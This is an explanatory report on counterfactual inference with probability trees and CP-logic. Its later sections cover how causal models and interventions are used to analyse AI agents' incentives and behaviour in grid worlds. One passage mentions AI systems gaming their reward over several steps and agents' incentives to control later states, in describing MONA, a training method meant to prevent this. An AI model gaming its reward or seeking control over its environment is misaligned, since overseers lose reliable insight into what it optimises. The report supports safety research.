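Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, objects to using counterfactuals in causal inference. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a treatment they did not receive, so conclusions may depend on assumptions that nobody can test. He argues that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting the effects of treatments. The barometer's range from 1/2 to 2/3 illustrates the difficulty, because every mechanism in that range predicts the same results for observations and for experiments on the weather or the barometer.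 More data of either kind would not narrow it.

Genewein and colleagues cite Dawid's critique and accept that some constructions lack well-defined empirical content. His objection also applies to Pearl's method, since an SCM specifies a mechanism that the data may not determine. But an SCM represents this assumption as a background variable that a critic can dispute, whereas in a tree the assumption can be hard to notice because it lies in an order of steps that seemed to be chosen for convenience.

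The dispute continues in medicine. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Stephen Senn call a recent approach by Pearl and others to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". Knowing the effects of interventions may be enough to choose a future treatment. Counterfactuals are harder to avoid in questions of blame, because these concern a single past case. Balke and Pearl apply their method to liability for unsafe products, and compute bounds on the counterfactual probability when the mechanism is unknown.

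*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a psychological model by Lucas and Kemp in which people answer counterfactual questions by compromising between what happened and what they expected beforehand. If cooking bacon had a prior probability of 0.5 and did happen, a compromise halfway between 0.5 and 1 gives it a probability of 0.75 in the counterfactual. CF does not compromise, because it keeps all the facts above the min-cut and discards all those below it.

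Rehder and colleagues taught 47 students how hormones in mice affect one another, then asked what would have been likely if a given hormone had been absent or present. A model that ignored the actual outcome fitted worst. Either Lucas and Kemp's model or a similar one was the best fit for about 70% of the students, though no model captured all their judgments. The questions asked what students would have expected if they had *observed* a different hormone level, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people reason about hypothetical interventions.

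### Were these the first counterfactuals on probability trees?

Genewein and colleagues describe their formalization of counterfactuals as original, but *Embracing Events in Causal Modelling* (Vennekens, Bruynooghe and Denecker, 2010) had introduced counterfactuals ten years earlier in CP-logic, whose causal laws generate Shafer's probability trees. In *Actual Causation in CP-logic*, Vennekens (2011) writes that this earlier work reproduced Pearl's analysis and gave better results for some examples, especially those with causal cycles.

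CP-logic has a different rule for deciding what carries over from the actual story. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2014) explains that each law that operated in the actual story keeps its actual outcome, while the outcomes of laws that never operated remain uncertain. In the paper's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and hit it with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 respectively. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's throw is also accurate but arrives too late. Under CP-logic, the bottle would certainly have broken if Suzy had not thrown. CF gives a probability of 0.8 if Suzy's decision comes first in the tree (with a zero-probability branch for not throwing), because the outcome of Billy's throw is drawn again.

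The laws add information that the bare tree lacked in the coin example. They identify Billy's throw as the same event wherever it appears in the tree. If each branching point of the weather tree has its own law, CP-logic and CF both give a probability of 5/8 that B would have been 1 had W been 0. They differ on what would have happened had W been 1, where CP-logic gives the observed reading probability 1 and CF gives it 7/8.

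Kiesel and colleagues proved that CP-logic's counterfactuals agree with Pearl's for programs whose equations have exactly one solution under every intervention, which includes all programs without causal cycles. A method based on probability trees can therefore match Pearl without resolving every random choice at the root, provided it records which steps belong to the same mechanism. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) also includes a proof that its treatment is equivalent to the one from 2010.

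The claim to originality is too broad if it covers all counterfactuals on probability trees. It is more plausible for the reset rule and for suppositions about arbitrary events, including the order in which things happen. DeepMind's working code may also have been new. In 2023, Kiesel and colleagues still knew of no implementation of the CP-logic method, and built their own software for counterfactuals in ProbLog, a related language.

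## Have the algorithms been used to analyse agents and their incentives?

Genewein and colleagues mention AI safety once, in a list of fields that have taken up causal reasoning, where they cite two papers on the incentives of AI agents. Shane Legg co-wrote both, and Pedro Ortega co-wrote one. None of the tree paper's examples contains an agent that makes a choice. Five months later all seven researchers published causal experiments on trained agents, but it is unclear whether those experiments used the tree algorithms. The tree calculations below are this report's own, as are the other figures marked that way.

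### What a tree would need to express an incentive

Research on agents' incentives mostly uses causal influence diagrams. These are causal Bayesian networks with added decision nodes, where an agent chooses, and utility nodes, which measure how well the agent does. In an example from Google DeepMind (2022), an agent sees an initial state and takes an action, and its reward depends on the state that follows. A square represents the decision, a diamond represents the reward, and a dashed arrow from the initial state to the decision shows that the agent knows that state when it chooses.

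*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains that an analyst can use such a diagram to work out what the agent would gain from knowing and what it would gain from controlling. *MONA* (2025) restates a simple test for control. In a diagram with one decision, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a utility node. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has no such incentive on the weather, because no arrow runs from the choice to the weather.

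A probability tree would need three additions to express an incentive: nodes where an agent sets the branch probabilities, a utility for each path, and a record of what the agent knows at each choice. Suppose a tree determines the weather first, then the barometer reading, then whether the agent takes an umbrella. If the agent has seen only the barometer, its choice probabilities must be the same in fine weather and in rain whenever the reading is the same. The definition of a probability tree does not enforce this. Game theorists group the nodes that a player cannot tell apart, and the colours of a staged tree could do the same job. *Measure-Theoretic Causality* gives a related example of a robot that dreams a conversation with a friend. The robot's mind produces both sides of the dialogue, but its own remarks cannot depend on what only the friend knows. Ortega notes that this restriction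 leads to essentially the same independences as treating the robot's actions as interventions.

With these additions, DO could measure an incentive. For example, an agent in the weather tree might want fine weather and be able to set the barometer. The probability of fine weather is 5/8 if the agent sets the reading to 0 and 3/8 if the agent sets it to 1, so the agent has a reason to choose 0. The difference comes entirely from the half of the tree where the barometer affects the weather, in which the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. An analyst could therefore use a tree to locate an incentive that exists in only one context. However, the analyst would need the probabilities, whereas the test for influence diagrams needs only the arrows.

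Influence diagrams have remained the standard formalism for this research. *MONA* presents a training method intended to stop a system from gaming its reward over several steps. It uses the path test to prove that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the state and rewards of the current step. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that holds for almost all influence diagrams meeting certain conditions. If an agent stays close to the best possible policy under every local intervention, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter for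 its utility.

All of this analysis starts from a diagram someone has already drawn. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls such analysis "descriptive" and contrasts it with measuring whether an incentive changes what an agent does. DeepMind's 2021 experiments were closer to this kind of measurement because they tested behaviour.

### Experiments on trained agents

The seven researchers published *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* in March 2021 with Jordi Grau-Moya and Markus Kunesch. Their method combines a simulator, in which an analyst can change the agent's surroundings, with a structural causal model of what might drive its behaviour. The analyst then uses a "causal reasoning engine" to answer questions about the model. The team estimated most probabilities from 1,000 rollouts, or complete runs of the agent in its environment. The agents were small neural networks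 that had learned by trial and error to collect rewards in grid worlds.

One environment, grass-sand, tests whether an agent follows the reward or something that correlates with it. The reward is on the left or right at the end of a short path, and the floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained in a version where the reward was always on the left when the floor was grass and on the right when it was sand. Agent B trained in a version where the floor and the reward's location were unrelated. When the team only observed the agents, both went left with probability 0.996 if the reward was on the left. The team then intervened to put the reward on the left without changing the floor. Agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability of going left fell to 0.536.

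An agent that looked only at the floor would score about 1/2 here, because half of the floors are grass. A small probability tree gives the same result. It determines a hidden side first, then the floor, then the reward, and finally the agent's move, which copies the floor. Observing the reward on the left (SEE) makes a left turn certain, whereas placing it there by intervention (DO) gives a left turn a probability of 1/2. The drop from 0.996 to 0.536 shows that agent A was not following the reward, but it doesn't show that the agent was following the floor, since another cue could also have been correlated with the reward. Testing whether it followed the floor requires changing the floor while leaving the reward alone, and the team's code also includes that intervention.

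In the gated-room environment, a gate determines which of two rooms an agent can enter, and each room offers a red and a green reward. Some agents have learned to prefer red and others green. For an agent that took the red reward with the gate on the left, the team calculated a counterfactual probability of 0.992 that it would also have taken red with the gate on the right.

The observed choice reveals the agent's preference, which then carries over to the supposed case. CF would do the same if the tree settled the preference first, then the gate, then the choice. It would keep what the choice revealed about the preference and draw the choice again. If, for illustration, each agent took its favourite colour 99.6% of the time, CF would return 0.996² + 0.004², or about 0.992. The question is easy because agents this consistent leave little room for the disputes about chance that make other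 counterfactuals depend on the order of steps.

Three further experiments are simpler:

- In a memory test, the team pushed agents sideways in a corridor to find out which of them remembered the floor colour and which used their own position as a reminder.
- In a pick-up task, they moved the reward to each quarter of a room to compare an agent that had trained with rewards everywhere with one that had trained on only part of the room.
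- In a key-door task, they changed the door and the key separately to trace how each affected the agent's chance of reaching the reward.

### Did the team use the tree algorithms?

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* may have used the algorithms. It shares authors with the tree paper, one of its diagrams shows rollouts branching like a tree, and it uses the phrase "causal reasoning engine", which *Measure-Theoretic Causality* applies to the tree notebook. But its models are structural causal models, and it does not cite the tree paper. The shared authors and vocabulary do not establish that the two engines were the same program.

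The code that Google DeepMind later released suggests that the experiments did not use the algorithms. Its notebook does not call SEE, DO or CF. It estimates a conditional probability by running the agent 100 times and dividing one count by another. It estimates the effect of an intervention by editing the game (for instance, moving the reward), running the agent again and counting the results.

In the software, named Agent Debugger, a node is a snapshot of the agent and the game at one moment. Unlike a node in a probability tree, it has no list of child nodes and no probabilities, so the tree algorithms could not run on it. It does store the agent's random seed, the number from which the program generates the agent's apparently random moves, and the game has its own seed. If an analyst changes something in a snapshot and continues the run, the seeds stay the same, just as the background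 variables do in an SCM. The design is therefore closer to Pearl's counterfactuals than to CF, which would draw the later moves afresh.

The notebook doesn't use this for the gated room. It moves the gate to the right in all 100 runs, including those where the agent had not taken its favourite colour, and counts how often the agent takes that colour. Strictly, this is the effect of an intervention on an agent whose preference the analyst already knows. The difference is negligible when agents almost always take the same colour, but it could be large for an agent that often switches colours.

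Counting runs also avoids having to build a very large tree. The agents have four moves, and the notebook's runs last up to 15 steps, so a complete tree of moves from a single starting position would have 4¹⁵ paths, or more than a billion. The tree algorithms would be practical only on a smaller tree that summarises the runs with a few variables, such as floor, reward and final position. An analyst could estimate that tree's branch probabilities from the runs and then apply SEE, DO and CF to it. This would be a sensible approach, but the released notebook doesn't include it.

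### Learning which way causation runs

The team's remaining experiment, mimic, is the best suited to a probability tree. A red agent and a blue agent each move left or right. One leads and the other usually copies it, but an observer does not know which one leads. This has the same structure as the barometer problem, with the leader in place of θ, so observation alone leaves the probability that blue leads at 0.5.

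The team broke the symmetry by controlling the red agent. If blue leads, it ignores red's move and goes left half the time. If red leads, blue will probably copy the forced move. When the team forced red to go left and blue also went left, the probability that blue leads fell to 0.361. When they forced red to go right and blue still went left, it rose to 0.823. In the barometer example, the same kind of update brought the probability of θ = 0 to 3/5.

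Bayes' theorem gives nearly the published values if the follower's move matches the leader's 90% of the time. In the released code, the moves match 95% of the time, because the code replaces the copied move with a random one in 10% of cases and half of these random moves match by chance. Running the notebook should therefore give noticeably different results from the published ones. The last two columns of the table were calculated for this report.

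| Red forced to | Blue moves | Published probability that blue leads | With 90% copying | With the released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.361 | 0.357 | 0.345 |
| Right | Left | 0.823 | 0.833 | 0.909 |

However, Ortega argued in 2011 that learning causes from experience requires constraints on the possible hypotheses as well as interventions. In mimic, the constraint is that either red or blue leads. If both were copying a third agent, blue would not respond to any push on red, and an observer who had ruled out a third agent would become increasingly confident that blue was the leader.

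Some interventions are more informative than others. Herlau (2022), in *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention*, works out how much an experimenter can expect to learn from one. Suppose X causes Y or Y causes X, with equal probability. The experimenter sets X to x and observes y. If X is the cause, this outcome has probability P(y | x). If Y is the cause, setting X makes no difference and the probability is just P(y). The logarithm of the ratio between them is the evidence in favour of X. Averaged over both hypotheses and all outcomes, the evidence gained for the true direction is

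½ Σ [P(y | x) − P(y)] log₂ [P(y | x) / P(y)],

where the sum runs over the values of y. Apart from the factor of ½, this is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Jeffrey divergence. By this formula, forcing the weather in the barometer example yields about 0.20 bits of evidence, and pushing an agent in mimic yields about 0.63 bits with 90% copying. The closer the link between cause and effect, the more an intervention reveals about its direction.

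The formula sometimes gives high scores to interventions that look unpromising. In one of Herlau's examples, X and Y each have four values, and both equal 1 in 90% of cases. Setting X to 1 yields only about 0.06 bits of information, because Y would probably have been 1 anyway, while setting X to a rare value yields about 1.7 bits (both figures were computed for this report). Herlau's method picks an informative intervention in this example with as few as 20 prior observations.

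In practice the experimenter has to estimate the probabilities from data, and the formula is sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Herlau therefore adds a small constant to every count, which makes the estimates more stable but can change which intervention looks best. In 100,000 simulated problems with eight values per variable, choosing the intervention with the highest estimated gain produced about twice as much evidence as choosing at random.

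The companion paper on active learning is the clearest later use of Genewein and colleagues' work, because it adopts their definition of an intervention. Herlau tested the method on a database of 108 real cause-effect pairs. Starting from 100 observations, it needed about 16 interventions on average to reach 95% certainty about the right direction, compared with 28 for random choice and 26 for an older method designed for Bayesian networks. The test stopped at 40 interventions, so these averages include some cases that never reached that certainty. In a simulation where one variable determined the causal order of two others, as θ does, the method also needed about half as many samples as random choice.

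These are small problems. The method adds up the results for every hypothesis and every possible outcome, and Herlau warns that the amount of computation quickly becomes prohibitive. Three variables have six possible causal orders, while ten have 3,628,800. Herlau suggests considering only hypotheses close to the currently favoured one, and sampling the outcomes instead of listing them all.

Herlau suggests that probability trees have seen "very limited use" in causal research because they hide independencies and lack a do-calculus, but expects these drawbacks to matter less when a program learns the causal relations than when a person reads them off a drawing. The tests in both papers use simulated variables and data sets, not AI agents. The only algorithm they need is DO, in the simplest case of setting one variable to one value. The learning method does not use min-cuts for compound events,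 precedence or counterfactuals.

### Limits of the agent experiments

The 2021 team acknowledges that its method depends on human labour. Someone has to watch an agent, guess what might be driving it and design an experiment to test the guess. In grass-sand, a person first had to suspect that the floor was influencing the agent. Neither the simulator nor a reasoning engine would have produced that hypothesis. Nor would the tree algorithms, which answer questions only about variables that the modeller has included.

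The team also did not quantify the uncertainty of its estimates. With 1,000 rollouts, a probability near 1/2 has a standard error of about 0.016. The fall from 0.996 to 0.536 is far too large to be chance, but agent A's 0.536 is only a little over two standard errors from the 1/2 of a pure floor-follower, so it is harder to tell whether those two differ. With the notebook's 100 rollouts, the standard error is 0.05, and the same gap could easily be chance. These standard errors were calculated for this report.

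The environments are small grids with a handful of objects, and an analyst can rewind and edit them at will. The released software supports only this family of grid worlds. Agents that work with people or on the open internet have no simulator that reproduces their surroundings so exactly.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates some of this labour for language models. It presents CHIVE, a system of AI agents that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model and explains it by editing prompts. Editing a prompt is like moving a gate in the gated room, because it changes one part of the situation and leaves the model as it was. In the paper's tests, agents with tools that read a model's internal activity predicted the results of such experiments no better than agents that had only read the transcript.
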